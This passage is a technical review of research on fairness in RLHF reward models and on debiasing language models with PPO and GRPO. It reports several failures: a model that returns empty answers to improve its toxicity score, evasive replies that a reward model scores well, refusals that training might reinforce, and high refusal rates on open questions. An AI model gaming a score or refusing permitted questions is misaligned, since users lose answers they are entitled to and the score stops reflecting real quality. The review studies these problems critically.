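$$\Delta(\pi)\le\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

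$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which the KL penalty restrains. A gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the bound allows any gap once the divergence reaches 0.5, or 0.32 if the original model already has a gap of 0.2. A small amount of training can produce this much divergence. In the previous section's example, a reward bonus of 0.2 with $\beta=0.05$ raised the frequency of one feature from 50% to 98%, and the divergence for that change alone is about 0.6.

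The bound can also fail below 0.5. The divergence is an average over all prompts, so a large change for a small group barely affects it. Suppose the same bonus applies only to prompts from a group that makes up a tenth of the data. The overall divergence is then 0.06, so the bound allows a gap of at most 0.35 for a model that started with none, but the actual gap is 0.48. The bound does hold for probabilities over the whole population, such as the chance that a prompt comes from the group *and* the response has the feature, but FARO's definitions compare rates within groups.

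**From reward to policy.** The most important guarantee is that a policy trained with a FARO reward model will be at least as fair, up to a small slack, as one trained with an ordinary reward model. The proof in the appendix correctly shows that, under the KL-penalised objective, a larger reward difference between two responses makes the best policy favour the higher-scoring one more strongly. It then concludes, without an argument connecting the two statements, that the policy's fairness gap must rise and fall with the reward model's. The November draft stated the theorem "under standard monotonicity assumptions", which amounts to assuming the missing step. The February version dropped those words without supplying the argument.

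The step is false for the soft gap that FARO constrains. The reward model from the earlier example has a soft gap of zero, while one that gives the preferred response a probability of 60% on every blue pair and 90% on every green pair has a soft gap of 30 points. If the original language model chooses each response half the time and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy's odds of choosing the preferred response are the reward model's odds raised to the tenth power, so a slight preference becomes nearly a certainty.

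| Reward model | Soft gap | Policy gives the preferred response (blue, green) | Policy's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fair" | 0 points | 98%, 60% | 38 points |
| Unconstrained | 30 | 98%, nearly 100% | 2 |

The reward model that satisfies the constraint produces the much less fair policy. FARO might not produce this reward model, since it also optimizes for predicting preferences accurately, but the proof only works if the step holds in general. A biased starting model is another problem. If it serves green users worse, an unequal reward could offset the difference, but an equal reward may leave it in place.

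Choi and colleagues also prove that there is a non-empty Pareto frontier, a set of settings where improving either fairness or accuracy worsens the other. Almost any closed and bounded set of outcomes has one, so a developer can't use this result to judge whether the trade-off is a good one.

### A census task and a post-processed model

Choi and colleagues first tested the FARO constraints on ACSEmployment, a task of predicting from American census data whether someone has a job. The experiment involved no language model or human preferences. It compared FARO with an ordinary classifier and with Fair-Bayes, which adjusts a classifier after training. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and the conditional gap is the one they call counterfactual.

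| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% ± 1.9 | 3.7 ± 2.6 | 11.2 ± 13.2 | 6.2 ± 2.1 |
| Fair-Bayes | 87.9% ± 1.4 | 2.6 ± 2.1 | 10.9 ± 10.5 | 6.3 ± 2.7 |
| FARO, demographic parity | 88.9% ± 1.3 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 11.1 ± 7.1 | 4.7 ± 2.1 |
| FARO, equalised odds | 88.4% ± 1.9 | 1.2 ± 1.0 | 7.3 ± 3.7 | 6.7 ± 2.6 |
| FARO, conditional | 88.4% ± 1.6 | 1.8 ± 1.0 | 10.5 ± 6.6 | 4.2 ± 0.8 |

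Each version of FARO had the smallest gap on the criterion it was trained for, and none lost accuracy. The reduction in the demographic parity gap is the clearest, though the ordinary classifier's gap was already small. The equalised odds results vary too much to support a conclusion.

The comparison with post-processing is less convincing. Separate thresholds can close a demographic parity gap almost completely, so a remaining gap of 2.6 points suggests that Fair-Bayes was not tuned for the same level of fairness. Choi and colleagues make a better case for training-time constraints when they argue that thresholds don't help a reward model much. PPO uses the score itself, so moving a cut-off leaves the reward as biased as before.

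### Stereotypes and toxic replies

For the language experiments, Choi and colleagues trained FARO reward models on PRISM, starting from three small models: Gemma-2-2B, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, a man carrying papers and a man using a wheelchair come into a lawyer's office, and the model has to say who couldn't understand the discussion. The question is ambiguous, so the right answer is "Can't be determined". Other questions, called disambiguated, include enough information to answer. A positive bias score means the answers lean towards stereotypes, a negative score means they lean against them, and zero means they lean neither way.

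The results for the demographic parity version are below.

| Model | Ambiguous: accuracy | Ambiguous: bias | Disambiguated: accuracy | Disambiguated: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 63.91% | 14.73 | 83.20% | −0.81 |
| Gemma, FARO | 63.20% | 6.81 | 83.93% | −1.01 |
| Phi, original | 42.14% | 11.91 | 71.92% | 1.42 |
| Phi, FARO | 46.55% | 9.15 | 71.99% | 1.01 |
| Qwen, original | 58.97% | 11.44 | 74.14% | −0.09 |
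| Qwen, FARO | 59.18% | 9.11 | 75.11% | −0.10 |

Bias on ambiguous questions fell by 54% for Gemma, 23% for Phi and 20% for Qwen, with almost no loss of capability on this test. When Gemma should have said that it couldn't tell, it still gave a definite answer about as often as before, but those answers followed stereotypes less. The conditional version did slightly better than demographic parity for Phi and clearly better for Qwen, where it cut bias by 30%. The equalised odds version reduced bias by only 5% to 12%.

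On disambiguated questions, Gemma's bias score moved from $-0.81$ to $-1.01$. This is a tiny increase in bias against stereotypes, although it would be an improvement by the paper's table, which marks lower scores as better.

A bigger problem is that the baseline differs from FARO in its training data and in how answers are produced, as well as in the fairness constraint. The original Gemma's scores are previously reported ones, while FARO's come from choosing whichever answer the reward model rates highest. The right comparison would have been an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM and used in the same way. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from FARO's constraints and how much from learning human preferences at all.

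The second test used HolisticBias, in which a user mentions an identity, such as "I'm a woman who is hard of hearing." The language model wrote ten replies, the reward model picked one, and a separate classifier rated its toxicity. The table gives the toxicity of the selected replies divided by that of replies taken directly from the language model, so lower is better.

| Model | Baseline | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Conditional |
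|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Phi | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| Qwen | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

Gemma's replies became much less toxic, but the other two models improved by at most 8% over their baselines. Equalised odds, the weakest version on BBQ, did best on toxicity for Gemma and Phi, so a developer couldn't have chosen the right criterion from the BBQ results. Average toxicity is also a bias score rather than a fairness gap.

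### Little evidence about trained policies

In both language tests, the reward model scored or reranked answers, and the language model that wrote them stayed the same. Another graph plots Gemma's accuracy and fairness gap for $\beta$ between 0.02 and 0.5. Since $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the graph implies that Choi and colleagues trained policies with FARO rewards. They describe it as confirming the drift bound and supporting the transfer theorem. But the paper does not describe the training procedure for these policies, including the algorithm and number of steps, or report a measured KL divergence. The graph also doesn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, although the theorem compares such policies with those trained on FARO rewards.

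Reranking gives some indication of what PPO would do, because both favour responses that score well. Picking the best of ten replies shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of up to $\ln 10-\frac{9}{10}\approx 1.4$, well past the point where the drift bound stops limiting anything. PPO can shift the distribution further, and a reward model that is fair on PRISM may not be fair on the responses that result.

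*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) used metadata from the preprint server arXiv to test eight leading reward models for group fairness and found significant unfairness in all eight. Song (2025), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, used the same kind of data to test reward models for demographic parity, then fine-tuned a small language model, Phi-1.5, and found that a reward model's bias can carry over into the policy. This finding is a reason to repair biased reward models, but it doesn't establish that constraining a reward model's average agreement will repair the policy.

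### Sharing reward equally

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, by Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, needs no group labels. It treats reward as a resource to divide among the training examples. Each pair's share is its margin, $a_i=R(x_i,y_i^w)-R(x_i,y_i^l)$, and training adds a bonus for equal shares. One version of the bonus is

$$F(a)=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i a_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

For two pairs with margins of 3 and 1, $F$ is $16/10=1.6$. If both margins are 2, $F$ reaches its maximum of 2. The idea is that length bias, category bias and social bias all show up as uneven rewards, so one penalty can reduce them all.

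Some rewards should be uneven, however. People may prefer one response strongly and another only slightly, and the reward model represents that difference by the size of the margin. Equal margins lose this information, much as independence from the category could hide the severity of a harm in GUARD.

The bonus didn't lower average accuracy on RewardBench, which was 78.4%, compared with 78.1% for an ordinary reward model. On CrowS-Pairs, it also reduced the difference in reward between more and less stereotyped sentences. Ouyang and colleagues then trained policies, using direct preference optimisation instead of PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of response quality, the bonus raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model from 16.7% to 20.5%. They didn't report whether those policies treated social groups more equally, so their experiments, like FARO's, leave open whether a fairer reward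 model produces a fairer policy.

### Scoring the reasoning instead

A reward model can also make decisions fairer without training the policy. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) had language models write out their reasoning on BBQ questions, used GPT-4o-mini to label 255,000 steps as biased or unbiased, and trained a small reward model on these labels. To make a decision, a language model then writes several chains of reasoning, and the reward model gives each chain $k$ an average fairness score $r_k$. The decision is a vote over the chains' answers, with weights proportional to $e^{r_k/\tau}$.

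Suppose two chains conclude that a defendant will reoffend and score 0.5 each, while a third reaches the opposite conclusion and scores 0.9. The two chains together outweigh the third when $\tau=1$, but the third outweighs them both when $\tau=0.2$. A developer can therefore trade consensus against fairness by changing $\tau$ when the decision is made, without retraining.

On COMPAS, the method cut the gap in false positives between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75% while keeping the same accuracy. It also reduced gaps by up to 40% in comment moderation and by more than 20% in screening job candidates. Because these gaps are differences in decisions between groups, reducing them is more direct evidence of fairness than a lower bias score.

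The labels are imperfect, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators 75% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. The method also depends on bias appearing in the written reasoning. As Hall and colleagues acknowledge, language models' explanations often don't reflect how they reached their answers, so a biased decision with an explanation that shows no bias would keep its full vote.

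## Training language models against a bias score, and the effect on general ability

The FARO experiments mostly used reward models to choose among finished answers. Researchers who train the language model itself against bias usually use a simpler method, scoring each response for how stereotyped or hostile it is and using the score as the reward. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) roughly halved a small model's toxicity on one test this way without lowering its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions. But those questions were the paper's only test of general ability. Other kinds of debiasing have made models lose knowledge in some subjects or deny real differences between groups, and much of this would not show up in such a test.

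### A reward for each response

Let $s(x,y)$ be the bias score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, from 0 (unbiased) to 1. PPO can maximise the average of $1-s(x,y)$, with the usual KL penalty. In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) had a language model play three people (aged 20, 40 and 60 when the subject was age bias) debating a topic, and then a referee who scored each statement's bias from 0 to 10. They fine-tuned the model on the statements with low bias scores, trained a reward model to give these higher rewards than the statements with high bias scores, and ran PPO with that reward model.

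The full method, which includes PPO, raised Llama2-7B's accuracy on the stereotype questions in BBQ from 40.6% to 62.8%. Supervised fine-tuning without PPO reached 60.7%, and it achieved at least 90% of the full method's gain on all four models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Most of the benefit seems to have come from imitating good examples, with PPO adding a little.

A bias score that rates one response at a time can miss a fairness gap, which is a difference between sets of responses. If a chatbot suggests nursing to 60% of the women who ask for career advice and to 20% of the men, no individual reply is hostile or wrong, and each may get a perfect bias score.

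Lowering the average bias score can leave the gap between groups unchanged. Suppose replies about women score 0.3 on average and replies about men 0.1. Training that lowers these to 0.2 and 0 improves the average reward, but the gap is still 0.2. If the reward penalises the gap directly, PPO could shrink it by making replies about men more biased. A reward based on each response's own score gives no incentive to do this.

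### GRPO: comparing responses to the same prompt

PPO uses a critic to estimate the expected reward, then compares the actual reward with that estimate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use a critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so removing it greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training.

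For each prompt, the policy writes $G$ responses and the reward model gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The rest works as in PPO, with the same kind of clipped objective, except that the KL penalty goes into the loss instead of the reward. The "group" in the name is a set of responses to one prompt, not a group of people.

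Suppose someone asks whether older workers can learn new software, and the model writes four responses. A reward of 1 would mean no bias.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks older workers | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.07 |
| Says they can't learn | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
| Says most of them can't | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Says they can, but slowly | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.60 |

The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.19. All the responses are biased, but training still makes the fourth more likely and the first two less likely. Reddy and colleagues argue that comparing responses this way suits social bias because nobody has to define a perfectly unbiased answer. If PPO sampled only the first response, it would make that response less likely without having a better one to reinforce.

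The formula also limits what a designer can do with a fairness penalty. Subtracting the same number $c$ from all four rewards lowers the mean by $c$, so the advantages stay the same. Multiplying all four by a positive number $k$ has no effect either:

$$\frac{(k\,r_i-c)-(k\,\bar r-c)}{k\,\text{std}(r)}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A designer might measure the fairness gap over a whole batch of prompts and subtract it from every reward. Under GRPO this penalty would have no effect, however large the gap, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward for each prompt. A-PPO's level term had the same weakness, though it cancelled only on average. A designer might also triple the bias penalty for replies about women because those replies are more biased. If the bias score is the only reward, this makes the rewards for each such prompt three times as spread out, and GRPO undoes the change when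 it divides by their standard deviation. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes the same problem in experiments on how much credit to give a model for answering "I don't know". Those experiments left out the division so that the size of the credit would matter.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences. Rewards of 0.951, 0.952, 0.953 and 0.956 give exactly the advantages in the table, even though all four responses would be nearly unbiased and the differences might be errors in the reward model.

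### BiasGRPO's data and reward model

Reddy and colleagues assembled 20,999 prompts. Of these, 10,000 were questions, mostly written by language models, that touched on 11 kinds of bias, such as bias about disability or nationality. Another 10,000 each contained the first 11 tokens of a real online comment, which the model had to continue. The last 999 were short scenarios, each followed by a question that the scenario doesn't answer, such as which of two people was a lawyer.

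The reward model has only about 100 million parameters. Its training data came from 2,930 sentences in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, arranged into 9,000 sets of four. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in each set, and a ranking algorithm converted these choices into scores from 0 (most biased) to 1 (least biased). A sentence about a chess player's strategic play scored 0.96, and one calling Arab people violent scored 0.

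They validated the reward model on 1,000 texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to write something toxic. They compared its ranking with the "identity attack" scores from Perspective API, an automated tool for rating comments. The rank correlation was 0.47, a moderate match, compared with 0.38 for the best of five existing models. Because identity attacks are openly hostile, the check gives little indication of how well the reward model recognises a politely worded stereotype.

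### Results on Phi-2 and Llama

The main experiment used Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier preference training. Reddy and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of good and bad responses. A classifier rated the toxicity of the model's text on RealToxicityPrompts and on BOLD, a set of prompts about different groups. They used only the ambiguous questions from BBQ.

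| Training | BOLD toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | BBQ accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0293 | 0.0282 | 27.50% | 38.43% |
| DPO | 0.0222 | 0.0234 | 28.23% | 39.41% |
| PPO | 0.0268 | 0.0262 | 29.96% | 39.29% |
| GRPO, 2 responses | 0.0243 | 0.0242 | 27.81% | 38.68% |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 0.0140 | 0.0198 | 31.23% | 39.41% |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 0.0124 | 0.0115 | 37.81% | 41.37% |

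The main version, GRPO with four responses, cut BOLD toxicity by 52%, compared with 9% for PPO. Its largest reduction was on prompts about religion, from 0.0703 to 0.0295. This version of GRPO did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the untrained model, DPO and PPO on both toxicity tests and on BBQ.

The BBQ result is less impressive than the ranking suggests, because the main version scored below the one-third accuracy expected from random guessing on three-option questions. Some of the sentences used to train the reward model also came from BBQ. This overlap probably doesn't explain the improvement, because GRPO reached 30.96% with a different reward model, based on human annotations.

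The reason GRPO did better than PPO is less clear. Reddy and colleagues point to the critic, whose error fell only from 0.251 to 0.213 during training. They also report that the standard deviation of the reward averaged 0.143 under PPO and 0.067 under GRPO, and take the lower figure as a sign of stability. But they don't specify whether these figures are for single responses or averages over four. Averaging four independent responses would halve the random variation even if nothing else about training had changed.

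GRPO also had more data to learn from. Over three passes through the prompts, PPO generated one response per prompt, for about 63,000 scored responses, while GRPO generated four, for about 252,000. Reddy and colleagues infer from GRPO's weak results with two responses per prompt that the method works because it compares larger sets. But larger sets also mean more scored responses, so a fair test would give PPO four responses per prompt too.

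On Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO again lowered toxicity the most, from 0.0169 to 0.0125 on BOLD. But BBQ accuracy fell with every method, from 48.69% to 48.65% with PPO, 48.27% with DPO and 47.15% with GRPO. Reddy and colleagues suspect that 999 scenarios resembling BBQ were too few for Llama to learn from. That might explain why accuracy didn't rise, but not why it fell, or why it fell most with the method that reduced toxicity most. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found similar side effects in ten language models with methods applied after training, where reducing one bias, such as gender bias, often affected others.

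### "The activist" instead of "he/she"

One training prompt asked the model to fill a blank with "he/she" in a sentence about an activist with a sense of justice. Phi-2 wrote "he/she" before training and after DPO or PPO. After GRPO, it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues argue that this is desirable because the instruction forces a choice between two genders. But the original answer hadn't assumed a gender, so it is hard to see what harm the new one prevents, and someone who needed a pronoun would have to ask again.

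Another prompt contained the claim that a jihadist was in the White House. The GRPO model replied that it had a friend who had served in the US Army. The reply neither repeats nor challenges this hostile claim. The reward model learned from isolated sentences, so a reply that changes the subject can score as well as one that corrects the user. This leaves the KL penalty as the main protection against irrelevant replies.

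Reddy and colleagues argue that if GRPO had damaged the model's understanding of prompts, its accuracy would have fallen on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The GRPO model answered eight more questions correctly than the original. The improvement was not significant ($p=0.15$), and DPO produced the same score. The reported 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 0 to 1.7 points, which makes a large loss on these questions unlikely.

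Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model follows instructions, stays on the subject, writes working code or reasons through several steps. FARO's nearly unchanged accuracy on BBQ is similarly narrow evidence. On Llama, TruthfulQA accuracy was 95.47% before training and after each of the three methods. Such high, identical scores suggest that something other than knowledge determined the answers, perhaps a preference for one position in the list. The claim that BiasGRPO doesn't reduce general ability therefore rests on one benchmark and, in effect, one small model.

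### Rewarding relevance and fluency as well

A designer can discourage evasive replies by adding other rewards. Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, did this for forms of discrimination found in China, including prejudice against people from certain regions or occupations. They used language models to generate between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs of prompts and responses in English, then labelled each response as neutral or discriminatory. A classifier trained on these labels supplies the fairness reward, which is its estimated probability that a response is neutral. Five other rewards make up a score for form:

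$$\text{Form}=0.30R_{\text{relevance}}+0.25R_{\text{length}}+0.15R_{\text{fluency}}+0.20R_{\text{no copying}}+0.10R_{\text{no repetition}}.$$

The total reward is a weighted average of fairness and form. Fairness has a third of the weight early in training, half in the middle and 64% at the end, so the model learns to write acceptable answers before the pressure to be neutral becomes strongest.

Suppose that late in training, a reply that changes the subject scores 0.95 for fairness and 0.40 for form, while a direct reply scores 0.90 for fairness and 0.80 for form. If fairness were the only reward, GRPO would favour the evasive reply. If the reward combined both scores, the evasive reply would get 0.75 and the direct reply 0.86, so GRPO would favour the direct one.

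Training Llama 3.1 in this way raised its fairness score from 0.74 to 0.93 and its relevance from 0.81 to 0.84, while fluency fell from 0.88 to 0.87. The reward included all three qualities, so these results show that GRPO optimised its reward, not that the model kept its general ability. Deng and Ji report no test of knowledge or reasoning, and no run with the fairness reward alone, which would show how much the other five contributed. Their classifier was 99.7% accurate on its validation set, but that doesn't rule out reward hacking.

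### The alignment tax of older debiasing methods

Broader tests have found losses from other ways of debiasing. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, borrowed the name that Ouyang and colleagues had given to the abilities InstructGPT lost in preference training. They tested GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama2-7B with six methods, none of which uses reinforcement learning:

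- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model on text in which the words for gender, race or religion vary systematically.
- Dropout adds random noise during training to weaken false associations.
- INLP and Sentence Debiasing remove directions linked to a protected attribute from the model's internal representations.
- Self Debiasing and Instructive Debiasing rely on written instructions to avoid bias.

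Phi-2 offers the closest comparison with BiasGRPO. For the TruthfulQA scores in the table, a language model judged the truthfulness of free-form answers. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects.

| Phi-2 with | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, judged | MMLU-Pro | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 31% | 43.0 | 24.6% | 0.002 |
| CDA, gender | 29% | 37.5 | 22.8% | 0.006 |
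| CDA, race | 27% | 34.0 | 23.0% | 0.009 |
| CDA, religion | 28% | 33.4 | 22.8% | 0.006 |
| Dropout | 30% | 40.4 | 23.9% | 0.002 |
| Self Debiasing | 31% | 42.8 | not reported | 0.001 |
| Instructive Debiasing | 30% | 40.0 | 24.7% | 0.000 |

CDA lowered Phi-2's accuracy by 2 to 4 points on TruthfulQA and by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, with a loss of up to 5 points in psychology. Toxicity on these prompts also rose. The model showed no improvement by this measure of bias to offset these losses.

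After Instructive Debiasing, Phi-2 appeared to have no toxicity because it gave an empty response to every toxicity prompt. A model can get a better bias score by doing less, as in the simulated hospital, where a smaller gap came with 35% fewer patients treated. After Sentence Debiasing for gender, 95% of GPT-2's responses repeated themselves, yet its judged truthfulness rose from 35 to 57, presumably because repetitive nonsense contains few false claims.

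Results for Llama2-7B depended heavily on the test. CDA for race cut its judged truthfulness from 80 to 40, but lowered its multiple-choice accuracy by 1 point on TruthfulQA and 0.4 on MMLU-Pro. Korkmaz and colleagues conclude that larger models generally lose less, but they tested only three, and scores fell most often for the middle-sized one, Phi-2. Its scores fell in 81% of comparisons, compared with 55% for GPT-2 and 44% for Llama2-7B. These percentages don't show how far scores fell, and random changes alone would lower about half of them.

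Their remedy, contrastive learning, trains a model on good and bad versions of the same text. They started with Reddit posts and the summaries that users had written for them. Translating a summary into German, French or Spanish and back produced a good variant. The bad variants included toxic rewrites, text in which GPT-2 had low confidence, and summaries with the names or numbers changed. Training minimises

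$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{contrast}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary error in predicting the summary. $L_{\text{contrast}}$ is small when the model's internal representations of good variants are close together and far from those of bad ones. It counts one and a half times as much when a batch contains toxic text.

With $\alpha=4$, the toxicity of Phi-2's summaries fell from 0.067 to 0.053, and their faithfulness to the original post rose from 0.044 to 0.239. Llama2-7B also improved on both measures. CDA reduced Phi-2's toxicity more, to between 0.018 and 0.047, but made the summaries less faithful. The results depended on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, GPT-2 was slightly more toxic and less faithful than with no training.

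Much of the gain in faithfulness may come from training on summarization, since the contrastive models were trained on 18,000 posts with summaries. The natural baseline is a model trained on the same summaries with $\alpha=0$, but the published comparison of $\alpha$ values starts at 1. Korkmaz and colleagues also don't report how the contrastive models did on TruthfulQA or MMLU-Pro, where they had found that debiasing lowered performance, so they haven't shown that their remedy prevents this damage.

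### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

A general test can miss a loss of ability that affects only questions about social groups. In experiments with Japanese data, *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) found that when debiasing prompts lowered a model's bias score, its accuracy on questions about culture tended to fall, while its general common sense mostly stayed the same.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, studied models that treat groups identically even when they shouldn't. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for a new director to Jewish candidates. The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on BBQ and another established fairness test,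 but rarely scored above 75% on the new questions. Prompts telling models to be unbiased nearly always made them worse at recognising genuine differences. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation might deny it when told to be fair.

Newer models over-correct as well. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on four of these sets. One set has questions about whether there should be an effort to raise the share of black or white Americans in a given occupation. The benchmark treats such an effort as right when the group is under-represented, which is a contestable value judgement. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with the third column calculated from the other two.

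| Method | Effort warranted | All questions | No effort warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76.8% | 60.4% | 44.0% |
| Asked to reconsider | 24.8% | 57.7% | 90.7% |
| Decides first whether groups matter | 89.7% | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Receives the correct decision first | 91.6% | 85.9% | 80.2% |

Asking the model to reconsider lowered its accuracy by 52 points on questions where group differences matter and raised it by 47 points on questions where they don't. The model had defaulted to equal treatment, yet its overall accuracy barely changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose a two-stage method in which the model first decides whether group membership is relevant, but this made it treat groups differently too often. When they supplied the correct decision, the model did well on both kinds of question, which shows that its weakness was in judging when a difference matters.

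These effects come from prompting, not training, and they vary. The second row averages three follow-up prompts, one of which only repeated the question. The separate results ranged from 4.8% to 63.1% where an effort was warranted, but the published tables label them inconsistently, so it is unclear which prompt worsened results the most. The follow-ups made GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6 worse at recognising differences on all four sets, while GLM-5.1 improved on two.

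Training on a bias score could teach a model the same default. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a question about the military draft. Three explain that the draft applies only to men, and the fourth declines to discuss gender. If the reward model was trained on stereotype benchmarks, it may score the refusal highest, and GRPO would then make refusals more likely. Reddy and colleagues didn't test for this.

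*Self-Debias* (2026) offers evidence that debiasing need not reduce general ability. When asked to correct themselves, ordinary models often got worse (Qwen3-8B lost 13.5 points on average), but a model trained to correct its own biased reasoning improved slightly. Without self-correction, the trained model scored 97.0% on BBQ, 93.1% on the science questions in ARC-C and 87.6% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Science and mathematics are a better check on general ability than TruthfulQA alone. Good scores on them don't rule out over-correction, though, and GPT-4o's results show that a high BBQ score doesn't either.

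In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise when groups should be treated differently. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on another model's explanations made its decisions more accurate but some of its own explanations more harmful. In one example, it correctly answered that a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but its explanation included the claim that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations cut the number of such cases by 73%. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, refusals fell from 34.3% for the original model to 3.0% for the final one, and appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%.
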